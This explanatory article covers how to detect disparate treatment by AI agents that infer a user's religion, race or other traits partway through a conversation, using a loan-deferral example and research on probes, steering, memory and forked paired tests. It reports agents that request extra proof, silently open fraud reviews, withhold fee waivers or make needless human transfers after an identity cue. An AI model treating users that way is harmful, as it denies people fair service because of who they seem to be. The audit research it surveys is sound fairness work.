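# Detecting Disparate Treatment That Emerges During Multi-Turn Conversations with AI Agents

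## What is disparate treatment in a conversation with an AI agent?

In US discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating one person worse than another because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, when the facts that should decide the matter are the same for both. The concept developed around employers, landlords and lenders, whose staff meet applicants and make decisions about them. Companies now use AI agents for some of these conversations. These agents are language models that can hold a conversation and also act, for instance by calling a software tool or granting a request. An agent often starts with little information about the person and learns more as the conversation continues. It can therefore handle a case fairly for three messages, then handle the rest differently because the fourth message hints at a protected characteristic.

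### A borrower at turn 4

Suppose a borrower asks a lender's agent to postpone one loan payment. The lender allows this for anyone who has paid on time for twelve months and has not deferred a payment in the past year. Over the first three turns (a turn is one user message and the agent's reply), the borrower gives an account number and explains that work has been slow. The agent looks up the account, confirms that both conditions are met, and asks for a new date. At turn 4, the borrower picks the 20th because they will be at the mosque for evening prayers until then. A remark about a wheelchair repair or a reunion at a historically Black college would point to disability or race instead of religion, but none of these remarks affects eligibility.

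A remark like that is a cue, meaning anything in the conversation or in stored context that states or suggests a personal characteristic. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, sort cues into names and other surface markers, writing style and dialect, and stated identity. People may never state their identity in a chat, but they always write in some dialect, as *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out. The borrower may therefore have been giving faint cues since the first message, before the new and much clearer one in turn 4.

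Disparate treatment occurs here if the agent, from its reply at turn 4 onward, decides or behaves differently toward the borrower because of the characteristic that the cue revealed. The definition does not require malice, which is useful because there is no settled way to ascribe malice to a language model. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's credit rule, *§ 1002.4 General rules*, disparate treatment is illegal with or without a conscious intent to discriminate. The rule covers the administration of existing accounts as well as loan applications, so it applies to a deferral request. It also forbids telling an applicant not to bother applying after he has mentioned that he is retired, a case similar to the one at turn 4.

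The protected characteristics vary by statute. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) reproduces the credit law's list, which includes race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The list omits disability, which the Fair Housing Act includes. The wheelchair version of the example is still disparate treatment in the ordinary sense of the words, whether or not credit law covers it.

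### Disparate impact is a different problem

Now suppose the agent closes every borrower's deferral request after two minutes without a reply. Borrowers who type slowly because of a disability will lose more requests than others, and the lender may have no good reason for the limit. This is disparate impact: a rule or system that is the same for everyone but produces worse outcomes for one group. Comparing two borrowers who differ only in the cue they mention at turn 4 would not detect this, because both get the same two minutes. The National Academies' *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* likewise notes that tests of landlords and estate agents cannot detect a policy that a firm applies uniformly.

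The distinction now matters more in American lending than it used to. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims, which reversed the position federal regulators had held since the 1970s. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), which says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading. If they do, borrowers will be left mostly with disparate-treatment claims under that statute. Disparate treatment and disparate impact can also occur together, as Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) note of civil rights practice generally in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*. For example, an agent could apply the same time limit to every borrower and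 also turn curt with those who mention a mosque.

### Bias toward the user and bias about someone else

Most research on bias in language models has looked at people the model never talks to. For example, a loan officer might paste a borrower's file into a model and ask for a recommendation. If the answer depends on the borrower's name, that is third-person bias. If the borrower writes to the model directly and gets a worse reply because of who they seem to be, that is first-person bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), introduced this distinction. In an example of first-person bias from Abeliuk and colleagues, two users make the same request for help negotiating a salary, but one gets assertive tactics and the other gets hedged suggestions.

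Some recent third-person results are reassuring. Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction. Closer to the running example, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an AI tool that checks the paperwork in debt-collection cases. The study ran 155 cases through the tool eight times each, using defendants' names that suggested different races and sexes, and the tool's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

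These results do not show that the lender's agent treats its own users equally. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that a model could pass every third-person benchmark and still give vaguer or poorer help to some of its users. The first large first-person study found little of this. Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT models a user's name before the first message, examined the reply to that message, and found no significant differences in quality between groups. They rated fewer than 0.1% of response pairs as reinforcing a harmful gender stereotype. But they examined only the text of a chatbot's opening answer, in conversations where nobody was asking for money and no cue arrived later.

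The deferral agent also fits both of the usual categories of bias. Abeliuk and colleagues classify loan approval under third-person bias, and advice and tutoring under first-person bias. The deferral agent talks to the borrower while deciding the borrower's case. A shift in attitude toward the user might make an ordinary chatbot less encouraging, but it might lead this agent to deny the borrower a month's grace on a loan.

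### What an agent can do differently after the cue

The most blatant change is a refusal, which would be easy to spot. The agent finds the borrower eligible at turn 3, then rejects them at turn 5. Several subtler changes can have nearly the same effect.

The agent can ask for more proof, such as two recent pay stubs that it would not have requested otherwise. It can call a different tool, opening a fraud review instead of recording the deferral, while the borrower sees only a message that the request is in progress. It can also offer less, such as a fifteen-day delay when thirty days were available, or thirty days without mentioning that the lender will waive the late fee on request. The CFPB's examples of disparate treatment include close human equivalents, such as a creditor that requires more documentation from a minority applicant and one that gives men fuller information than similarly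 situated women.

An AI agent can give some users less help without refusing their requests. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested mental-health questions with different identity disclosures written into them, and recorded no refusals in any condition. Counting refusals would therefore have missed one case in which all three runs of the model gave a mother emotional support but held back the practical guidance unless she asked again.

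Escalation to a human is harder to classify. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) documents customer-service agents that transfer people to a human when the agent could have completed or refused the request. In one exchange, a shopper asks for a price difference as a gift card instead of a PayPal refund, and the agent explains why it can't do that, then transfers the shopper anyway. Nothing suggests that the shopper's identity influenced the transfer. Because agents make unnecessary transfers regardless of identity, a single transfer after turn 4 is poor evidence of disparate treatment. Whether a transfer hurts the borrower also depends on who answers and how long the queue is.

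Finally the agent can grant exactly the same deferral in a colder or more condescending tone.

It helps to distinguish the agent's decisions from its manner. A decision changes what the borrower gets or has to do, and it usually leaves a trace in the system's records, such as a tool call or a document request. Manner is how the agent conducts the exchange, including its warmth, its hedging, and the length and clarity of its explanations. To judge manner, a person or another model has to read the text. The distinction is less clear when the agent omits information, but it seems right to count an omission as a decision if it changes what the borrower gets or has to do. For example, an agent that leaves out the fee waiver has arguably only been less forthcoming, but the borrower pays the fee as a result.

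Housing research shows that an investigator who records only the main decision can miss disparate treatment. In the 1977 national study, it was not uncommon for agents to tell Black homeseekers that nothing was available or to refuse to meet them, according to *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015). By 2012, minority homeseekers were generally as likely as equally qualified White homeseekers to get an appointment and hear about at least one home, but agents told them about fewer homes and showed them fewer. Treatment can also differ in manner. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) reviews a 2009 study of 4,728 pairs of emails to American landlords, who replied faster, at greater length and more politely to inquirers who seemed White.

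### Where the paired test comes from

The standard way to test whether the cue at turn 4 made the difference is to use a matched pair, two conversations that are the same except for that cue. In one, the borrower spends evenings at prayers at the mosque, and in the other, at rehearsals with a local choir. The account, the request and the date stay the same.

Civil rights groups were testing for disparate treatment long before chatbots existed. Oh and Yinger trace the first published housing tests to a committee in East Manhattan. In November 1953 and March 1954, it sent a Black person or couple to a broker's office to ask about a certain type of apartment, then sent a White tester to ask for the same thing after they left. The committee found discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms it visited. In August 1960, a New York civil rights group used the method to help a family who had heard that a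 Brooklyn apartment was gone. Over five days, White callers were told that the apartment was still available, while callers who identified themselves as Black were told that it had been rented.

The US housing department expanded the method nationwide in 1977, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. In the procedure that emerged, as Oh and Yinger describe it, researchers start with a random sample of advertised homes. They give each pair of testers similar incomes and household details to present, chosen to fit the advertised home. The testers approach the housing agent separately, usually in random order, and each fills in a report without contacting the other.

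Critics pointed out that training cannot erase every difference between two testers, and that testers who know a study's purpose may unintentionally help produce the expected result. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), avoided both problems by sending résumés instead of testers, a technique that researchers in Britain had already used. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and randomly assigned each one a distinctively White or distinctively African-American name. They drew the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in a street survey did not reliably connect with the intended race. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African-American names about 15. Because the names were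 assigned at random, the researchers could attribute the gap to the names.

Researchers have since applied the method to language models. Samad and colleagues modelled their study on paired housing tests. They asked seven models to recommend zip codes to homebuyers, with the buyer's race either stated in the prompt or left out, and found some racial steering in every city they tested. A model is in some ways easier to test than a broker, because the tester can run both versions of a conversation with no memory carried over between them, and repeat them as often as the budget allows.

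In most of these tests, the cue is present from the start. A résumé has the name at the top, and a broker sees a visitor at the door. The closest human parallel to a cue that appears partway through may be the 2012 housing study, which for the first time recorded how housing agents treated testers on the telephone, when they might or might not have identified the caller's race, as well as during the later visit. With an AI agent, a tester can copy the conversation at turn 4 and continue each copy with a different remark, a design known as a fork.

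### Why one conversation rarely proves it

Suppose the borrower mentions the mosque and the agent refuses the deferral. The refusal looks discriminatory, but the transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done if the borrower had mentioned choir practice instead. The agent may have misread the account or misapplied the twelve-month rule, and made the same mistake with everyone that day.

A single matched pair provides the missing comparison but proves little, because language models can give different answers to identical input. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses one in five eligible borrowers, regardless of what they mention. If a tester runs the same conversation twice, the two decisions will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the tester had labelled one of the two runs as the Muslim borrower's, that run would get the refusal in half of those disagreements. This background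 rate of disagreement is the noise floor, and a cue has to produce a difference that stands out above it.

Eloundou and colleagues asked an OpenAI model "What is 44:4" before it had been through the last stage of its training. For a user called Melissa, it answered with a ratio of adults to infants, and for Anthony, it brought up chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The researchers caution against drawing a conclusion from even the first pair of answers, although the difference looks damning.

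Human testers faced the same problem. Another customer may rent the apartment between two visits, or an agent in a hurry to get home may show the late-afternoon visitor fewer places. Turner and James describe a small experiment from the 2000 national study in which a third tester, of the same race as the second, visited after the usual two. Agents treated the two same-race testers differently as well, and the comparison suggested that most, if not all, of the cases in which agents had seemed to favor minority visitors were due to chance. With models, random variation can be even larger relative to the effect being measured. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, had three models pick apartments for renters from a fixed list, changing only an identity cue. On every main outcome, results varied more between repeated runs with the same identity than between runs with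 different identities, and 47 of 48 planned comparisons showed no effect.

Occasionally, a single transcript can be strong evidence by itself, such as when an agent writes that it is refusing because of the borrower's religion or says that a requirement applies only to Muslims. Courts are also used to reasoning from the facts of one encounter, and Turner and James note that this made paired tests suitable for litigation from the start. But even the Brooklyn family's case rested on several callers asking about the same apartment over five days.

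## How does a cue come to influence an agent's later decisions?

Suppose the borrower mentions the mosque at turn 4 and the agent decides on the deferral at turn 6. The remark would most likely influence that decision through the conversation text, which the model rereads at every turn. The model uses that text to estimate who the borrower is, and the estimate affects what the agent asks and which tools it calls. The agent's replies are then added to the text and influence later replies. If the lender's system saves a summary afterwards, the remark, or a guess based on it, may still be in use a month later.

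Experiments support some of these steps much better than others. Models pick up characteristics that users never state, and altering the internal signal for those characteristics changes the models' recommendations. Irrelevant facts in an agent's memory can change its tool calls, and earlier verdicts in a conversation can change later ones, but those experiments did not involve race, religion or disability, so applying these two findings to the borrower takes some inference.

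### The cue stays in the text

A language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so each time the borrower sends a message, the software around the model resends the whole conversation, including the lender's instructions, the earlier messages, the agent's replies and the results of any account lookups. The model uses all of this to write its next reply. An earlier remark about evening prayers is therefore still part of the input at turns 5, 6 and 7, just as the payment history is, unless the conversation gets so long that the software cuts or condenses older turns.

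That much is simply how the software works. Experiments have to settle what the model makes of the remark.

### The model forms an estimate of the user

Researchers call it implicit personalisation when a model adapts its answers to characteristics that it has inferred but the user hasn't stated. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tracked it through conversations. They scripted 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user says hello and then, in six more rounds, asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Every user message came from a template with a blank for the item, so the researchers controlled exactly what the user revealed. For the blanks, they had 404 stereotyped items, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men, and a few neutral ones, such as bread and water. Most of the stereotyped items came from social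 science articles. The 13 groups they studied covered age, gender, race and socio-economic status.

| Introduction | Topics in the six rounds | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no personal information | Neutral | 250 |
| Gives no personal information | Stereotyped for one group | 3,000 |
| States the user's group | Neutral | 3,250 |
| States the user's group | Stereotyped for a different group | 7,500 |

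Three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) generated the replies. The researchers examined each model right after the introduction, then after one, three and six more rounds.

Neplenbroek and colleagues used linear probes, among other methods. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer, such as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. If a linear probe can predict a user's race from the activations, they contain that information in an easily usable form, though the probe can't show whether the model uses it. Neplenbroek and colleagues added the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is" to the conversation and took the activations at that point. They trained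 the probes on the introductions alone, with an extra class for introductions that gave no information, and the probes classified the introductions with 100% accuracy.

Surprisal, measured on the same unfinished sentence, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular next word, so a likely word has low surprisal. If the model gives "female" a probability of 1/2 and "male" a probability of 1/8, their surprisals are 1 bit and 3 bits, and the model favors "female".

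The researchers also had the user ask the agent questions that required it to guess the user's race. Some were direct ("What is my race?"), while others didn't mention race, such as a request for a story about the user attending a festival from their culture. The researchers kept these questions and answers out of the conversation history so they couldn't affect later rounds.

The identities that users stated mostly continued to influence the models later in the conversation. When a user gave their age and then discussed neutral topics, the correct age group still had the lowest surprisal in about 90% of conversations six rounds later. For gender in Gemma, the figure fell further, to 69%. Measured with the probe, Llama stayed above 90% on every attribute, while OLMo fell to 67% for age.

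The borrower is more like the user who states nothing. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Llama also wrote one of these users a festival story full of Korean street food and K-pop. Yet when the user asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. If an auditor asked the lender's agent whether it knows the borrower's religion, the agent would probably say no, and the auditor would learn very little from that answer.

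The percentages need careful interpretation because the researchers trained the probes on greetings and applied them to conversations about hobbies. Even after neutral topics, the readings for Llama and Gemma had begun to default to "child". Comparing stereotyped conversations with neutral ones corrects much of that problem. The difference in exposure is harder to correct for, because these users touched on one group's stereotypes in six consecutive rounds, while the borrower mentions a mosque once.

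Stereotypes could even override the identity a user had stated. For non-binary users, White users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe picked the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Llama and OLMo were less affected, with errors mainly on gender, where the probe put Llama's users in the wrong group up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes also affected some answers. Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 7.8% to 26.3% of its replies to indirect questions.

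Probes like these now cover more than the usual demographic categories. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports results for 13 user attributes in three models of similar size.

### Changing the estimate changes the output

A probe might detect a by-product that has no effect on the model's output. To test this, researchers alter the activations and see whether and how the output changes, a technique called steering.

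Neplenbroek and colleagues took the weights that their probe had learned for a group, multiplied them by a constant, and added them to the activations in ten of the model's later layers while it answered questions about the user. When stereotypes had clashed with an identity the user had stated, steering towards the stated group worked well, giving that group the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. If the constant was too large, the answers degenerated into the name of the group. For users who hadn't stated an identity, the researchers steered towards "no information", but this mostly failed, and answers to the indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. The borrower would need a method that stops the model from guessing, which this one didn't do.

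All of those outcomes are about whether the model mentions a group. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested a more ordinary behavior, film recommendations. They used matched five-turn dialogues with either a cue or neutral filler in each user message, and ended every dialogue with the same request for five films. Across five open models and nine groups, the cues changed the films significantly in 31 of 45 combinations. The change was significant in every model for cues for Black users and for children, and in no model for cues for White users. When dialogues mixed cues for two characteristics, such as race and age, the second cue moved the output further, but the combined shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

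Yan and colleagues then subtracted the activations in each neutral dialogue from those in its cued twin. Larger differences went with larger shifts in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. This doesn't prove that the activation differences caused the shifts, because a more unusual dialogue could produce both. So in three of the models, they removed the part of the activations that lay along the average difference for a given characteristic. At the strongest setting, which subtracts five times as much as deleting that part would, removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B cut the share of race-associated films by about 13 percentage points in dialogues that also contained age cues. Removing a random direction changed the share by 0.1 points. But across 18 tests on the three models, the targeted kind of content fell significantly in only seven.

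It is less clear what the signal represents. A dialogue about Kwanzaa differs from its matched neutral dialogue in both topic and what it suggests about the user, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that the model infers an identity first. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), steering along directions linked to a model's assumptions about the user made it less sycophantic, but those directions may also reflect correlated language rather than a single internal belief. This may not matter much to the borrower, because matched pairs can reveal a difference in treatment whether the model inferred a religion or just reacted to a word.

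### From the estimate to questions and tool calls

The lender's agent does more than recommend films, and the evidence on document requests and tool calls is thinner.

An agent that has already guessed something about a user has less reason to ask about it. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, compared support agents that could consult a memory of earlier sessions with the same agents without one. Agents with memory asked an open question about a personal attribute in 10.7% of replies, compared with 14.2% for agents without it. The agents with memory also carried over something from an earlier session in 38.1% of replies, for instance by assuming that the user worked changing shifts. A lender's agent that assumed a user had irregular income might ask for pay stubs without first checking whether the assumption was true.

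The best evidence on tool calls comes from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models professional tasks along with irrelevant memories about the user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels and the task is to merge a large product catalog. The tool's setting for how thoroughly to check the data should be "comprehensive", but the model may pick "quick". The researchers built 105 such scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and four other fields. The models moved 5% to 12% of the critical settings to a worse value when the memories were neutral, and 38% to 83% when the memories suggested impatience, thrift, a taste for risk or a similar trait.

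These are worst-case rates, because an AI model had rewritten the scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, and the memories often shared vocabulary with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories helped only partly. It reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% for neutral memories.

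Dabas and colleagues also examined the activations of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They found the direction that corresponded to explicit instructions to be impatient, cheap and so on, and irrelevant memories about the user shifted the activations the same way. Shifting them back restored the correct setting in 49 of the 66 calls that had drifted.

None of this involved race, religion or disability. The study didn't vary income either, though a habit of always buying the cheapest item might serve as a cue about it. Each scenario was also a single request with one fixed tool, so the study can't show whether a cue would lead an agent to open a fraud review instead of recording a deferral. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that demographic personas could make agents worse at carrying out tasks, but the personas were assigned to the agents, not the users. From these findings,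 it seems quite likely that a guess about the borrower's religion could change a tool call, but that is an extrapolation.

### The agent's replies become input too

The agent's own messages stay in the conversation along with the borrower's. Suppose the remark about the mosque makes the agent's reply at turn 4 slightly more guarded, and the agent writes that it will have to check something first. That sentence is then part of the model's input at turn 5, so later replies could stay guarded even if the borrower never mentions religion again.

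*AMEL* (accumulated message effects on LLM judgments; Temkit, 2026) tested a general version of this idea without demographics. Twelve models from five providers answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone, and also after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with the answers already filled in. Those answers were 90% "no" in some histories, 90% "yes" in others and evenly split in the rest. Temkit planned ten runs of each condition, and the whole experiment took 84,088 calls.

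The history changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, including any changes due to chance. The average shift was small, at about five percentage points. Its Cohen's d (the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) was −0.17, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The effect was larger (−0.36) on items where the model had been close to undecided, and smaller (−0.15) where it had given the same answer every time. If agents behave similarly, a bad start to a conversation would harm a borrower with a borderline case more than one who clearly qualifies.

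The length of the history made no measurable difference overall, with five turns shifting the answers as much as fifty. In a smaller test on two models, it didn't matter whether five skewed turns came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or scattered through it. However, Temkit has no data below five turns, so one earlier answer might be enough, or it might take several. And when he looked at the underlying probabilities instead of the final answers, those of Llama 3.2 3B kept shifting between 5 and 50 turns.

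A bigger problem is that Temkit's formula implies a different direction of shift from the one he describes. He writes that a history pulls models towards its prevailing answer, and more strongly when that answer is "no". But after histories of mostly "no", the score is the change in the share of "no" answers, and it averaged −0.113, so the models said "no" less often than they had with no history. In a follow-up on GPT-4.1 Nano, the probability of "yes" also rose from a starting value of 0.13 after both kinds of history. The study is decent evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones, but poor evidence that one harsh reply leads to another.

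Temkit also wrote nearly all of the histories in advance. In the one experiment where models built up their own, some runs presented the good items first and the bad ones last, and the models said "no" more and more often. He interprets this as drift, but an unbiased judge would also have said "no" more often as the items got worse. The earlier questions were also about unrelated items, whereas the lender's agent is partway through one person's case and might stick to its earlier position more firmly, or less. So it is still a guess that a cooler reply at turn 4 helps cause a refusal at turn 6.

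### Summaries and stored memory

Many assistants write a summary or a list of facts after a conversation and add the relevant parts to the model's input next time. A cue from a conversation in March can then be in the input before the first turn of a conversation in April. The stored version may also leave out the cue's original context. Dabas and colleagues ran the preferences from their study through three widely used memory systems, which often stored remarks about private life as general directives. The model then received these directives without the context that would have marked them as irrelevant.

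In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether stored facts about a user affect how well a model reasons about something else. They invented thirty user profiles and wrote two versions of each, one with money and connections and one without. They put these profiles into the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) and then gave the model a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions about other people. In one question, Kevin gets an unexpected promotion, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The right answer, joy, shouldn't depend on who is asking. The researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions because human reviewers thought the answers might depend on the user.

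Of 15 models, 11 scored significantly differently with a user profile in memory than without one, and nearly all of those did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90.9% without a profile to 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. Six models scored significantly higher for advantaged users, by one to about five points, while Qwen2.5 7B scored seven points higher for disadvantaged users. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Llama 3 models, adding any profile changed the score far more than switching between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles did. An auditor who compared these three models only with and without memory would therefore find a large effect that is mostly not disparate treatment.

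The researchers also adapted a second test so that the user asks for advice, which is closer to the borrower's situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men, while Qwen3 4B Thinking gave them better advice. These profiles were complete before the conversation began, though, so no model had to infer one from passing remarks.

*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a much longer exchange. Six models, each tested with three memory systems, answered exam questions over 100 turns. The simulated user sometimes wrapped a question in a prejudiced anecdote, such as one about an older colleague who couldn't cope with new software. Every 20 turns, the researchers paused updates to the memory and had the model score people from 0 to 100 on salary, creditworthiness, trust and similar matters.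 The scoring used a benchmark of 3,776 scenarios in which the people differ in only one characteristic.

Bias is measured as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which is zero when every group has the same average. Before any conversation, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave otherwise identical Asian, White, Hispanic and Black workers average salary scores of 56, 51, 42 and 39, a standard deviation of about 6.9.

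When 30% of the user's messages contained a prejudice, DeepSeek's average spread across nine characteristics grew over 80 turns by 5.65 points with one memory system (Mem0) and by 1.72 with another (Letta). For Claude 3 Haiku, the growth ranged from 0.23 to 2.43. The spread stayed fairly flat for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Prejudice about one characteristic also increased the spread on a different one in 70% of combinations, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random drift. The growth fell by roughly half when a capable second model inspected the retrieved memories and labeled the biased ones.

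So remarks in memory can alter numerical judgments dozens of turns later, and the borrower's case depends on a similar effect. But here the models accumulated the user's prejudice about other people and learned nothing about the user's own race or age. Also, a remark about going to prayers isn't an argument for treating anyone worse.

Kaneko and colleagues study how an agent's record of a user grows. They took 300 profiles from a US census survey, each with 24 attributes including race, disability and income, and had Claude Sonnet 5 play these people in 80 sessions with each of four support models. The simulated users made the same requests whether or not the agent had access to its memory. In their opening messages, they also disclosed exact personal details at almost the same rate, 21.2% with memory and 20.5% without. After the agent had replied, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1%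 without. The record grows when the agent mentions something it has stored or guessed, the user confirms it or lets it pass, and the next summary includes it.

Each time the agent mentions an attribute, later mentions also become more likely. The researchers tested this by continuing the simulations for ten more sessions and deleting the agent's mentions of some attributes from its replies. The model newly inferred 58 out of every 1,000 attributes, compared with 96 without the deletions. Users' first disclosures of exact details fell by 2.3 times as much as predicted from the effect of single replies.

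Users had no good way to break the loop. Correcting a wrong guess revealed the truth, while ignoring it let the error stay in the record. Declining to discuss the subject could also backfire. After a user declined to talk about health insurance, the model's next guess became more accurate for people without insurance and less accurate for people with it, a difference of 33 percentage points. However, instructing the agent not to state or presuppose personal attributes unless the user raised them reduced what the record revealed to about the level without memory, with little loss of helpfulness.

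Kaneko and colleagues measured what a record reveals, not whether anyone got a worse decision because of it. Most of their users were simulated, although in a pilot with eight people, the agent first inferred more about each of them while its memory was on. For the borrower, the finding means the agent might bring up the mosque next month without being asked. It might also have recorded a wrong guess, perhaps that the borrower is a recent immigrant because they pray in the evenings, and the borrower may never find out.

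## How is a paired multi-turn test built and analysed?

The two conversations in a matched pair differ only in the remark at turn 4, but the tester still has to decide whether the simulated borrower then follows a script regardless of the agent's replies or reacts to them as a real person would. The choice matters because disparate treatment may lead the agent to refuse the deferral, or to make the process so tedious that the borrower gives up.

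### Scripts, forks and free-running conversations

The simplest design is a fixed script. The tester writes the borrower's six messages in advance, with two versions of the fourth. In version A the borrower wants the 20th because of choir rehearsals, and in version B because of evening prayers at the mosque. The tester runs each version with a fresh copy of the agent, which has the same instructions and looks up the same account. The agent writes its own replies and makes its own tool calls. The tester records whether it grants the deferral at turn 6, then repeats the test with other accounts and other reasons for needing a deferral.

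The difference between versions estimates the cue's effect on the decision when the borrower's other messages stay the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same logic to study how a model's earlier replies affect its later work. They took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's recorded messages. They note that this method leaves out any effects that would come from the user reacting differently.

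That exclusion is a serious limitation for the deferral. If the agent responds to the mosque remark by asking for pay stubs, the scripted borrower still says at turn 5 that nothing else has changed, which doesn't answer the request. The agent may then refuse because it never got the pay stubs, and that refusal would be partly a result of the script.

In two scripted runs, the agent's replies at turns 1 to 3 differ slightly by chance, before any cue has appeared. A fork removes these early differences. The tester runs the conversation once to the end of turn 3, saves everything, including the tool results and the state of the account system, and makes two copies. The tester then continues one copy with the choir and the other with the mosque. Any difference in the next reply comes from the cue or from chance at that point. A fork therefore estimates the cue's effect on the agent's next reply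 or decision after one particular history, and the tester needs many histories in case some are unusual.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, forked 482 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. They forked each conversation around the first reply that an automated judge scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behavior. Rewriting that reply to be safer lowered the scores of the chatbot's later replies by about 0.4 points, and the difference persisted over the five turns they followed.

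In another experiment, they rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply. They also regenerated the chatbot's reply to the original message instead of reusing the one in the transcript, and the lender's tester should do the same. They had selected the transcript for its bad reply, so a rerun would tend to look better whatever they changed. Likewise, if the agent refuses one in five borrowers regardless of what they mention, a tester who reruns a refused mosque conversation with the choir remark will get no refusal four times out of five.

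The effect of a change may not appear until later turns. In *DialFork* (2026), researchers injected an instruction at a chosen turn, the fork, and human readers tried to identify where the assistant's behavior changed. Among the forks they confirmed, readers placed the change exactly at the fork in 67% and later in most of the rest. A tester who looks only at the reply to the cue could miss a delayed effect.

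How the tester picks the turn also matters. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes having a language model read a transcript and pick the user turn where a different reply would probably change the agent's behavior most. This works well for finding failures, but forking at such turns would overstate how much a cue matters in an ordinary conversation.

In a free-running pair, two simulated borrowers have the same account and the same need for a deferral, and differ only in how they spend their evenings. Each talks to the agent until the agent decides or the borrower gives up. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses similar simulated customers to study complaint handling. They first tell the agent part of their story, reveal more depending on how it responds, and then either accept a resolution or leave. About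 5% of customers with airline complaints left when the agent was GPT-5, compared with 46% when it was GPT-4o mini.

A free-running pair estimates the total effect of the cue, including its effect on the path the conversation takes. For example, suppose the agent asks 5% of choir singers and 15% of mosque-goers for pay stubs. It grants the deferral to everyone who sends them, but a fifth of the people it asks give up. Then 1% of choir singers and 3% of mosque-goers lose the deferral, even though the agent hasn't refused anyone. A fork that stopped at the agent's next reply would show the extra requests but not the lost deferrals.

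The disadvantage is that free-running conversations diverge for many reasons, and the simulated users add errors, so the tester needs more pairs. The cue also has to appear at a set turn, since a simulated borrower might otherwise mention the mosque at turn 2 or never. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit that can give simulated users scripted instructions during a conversation and that saves the messages, tool calls and random seeds.

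The best design for the lender is probably to fork the conversation at turn 4 and have simulated borrowers continue both copies. The copies then share the first three turns, and the borrowers can still react to what the agent does.

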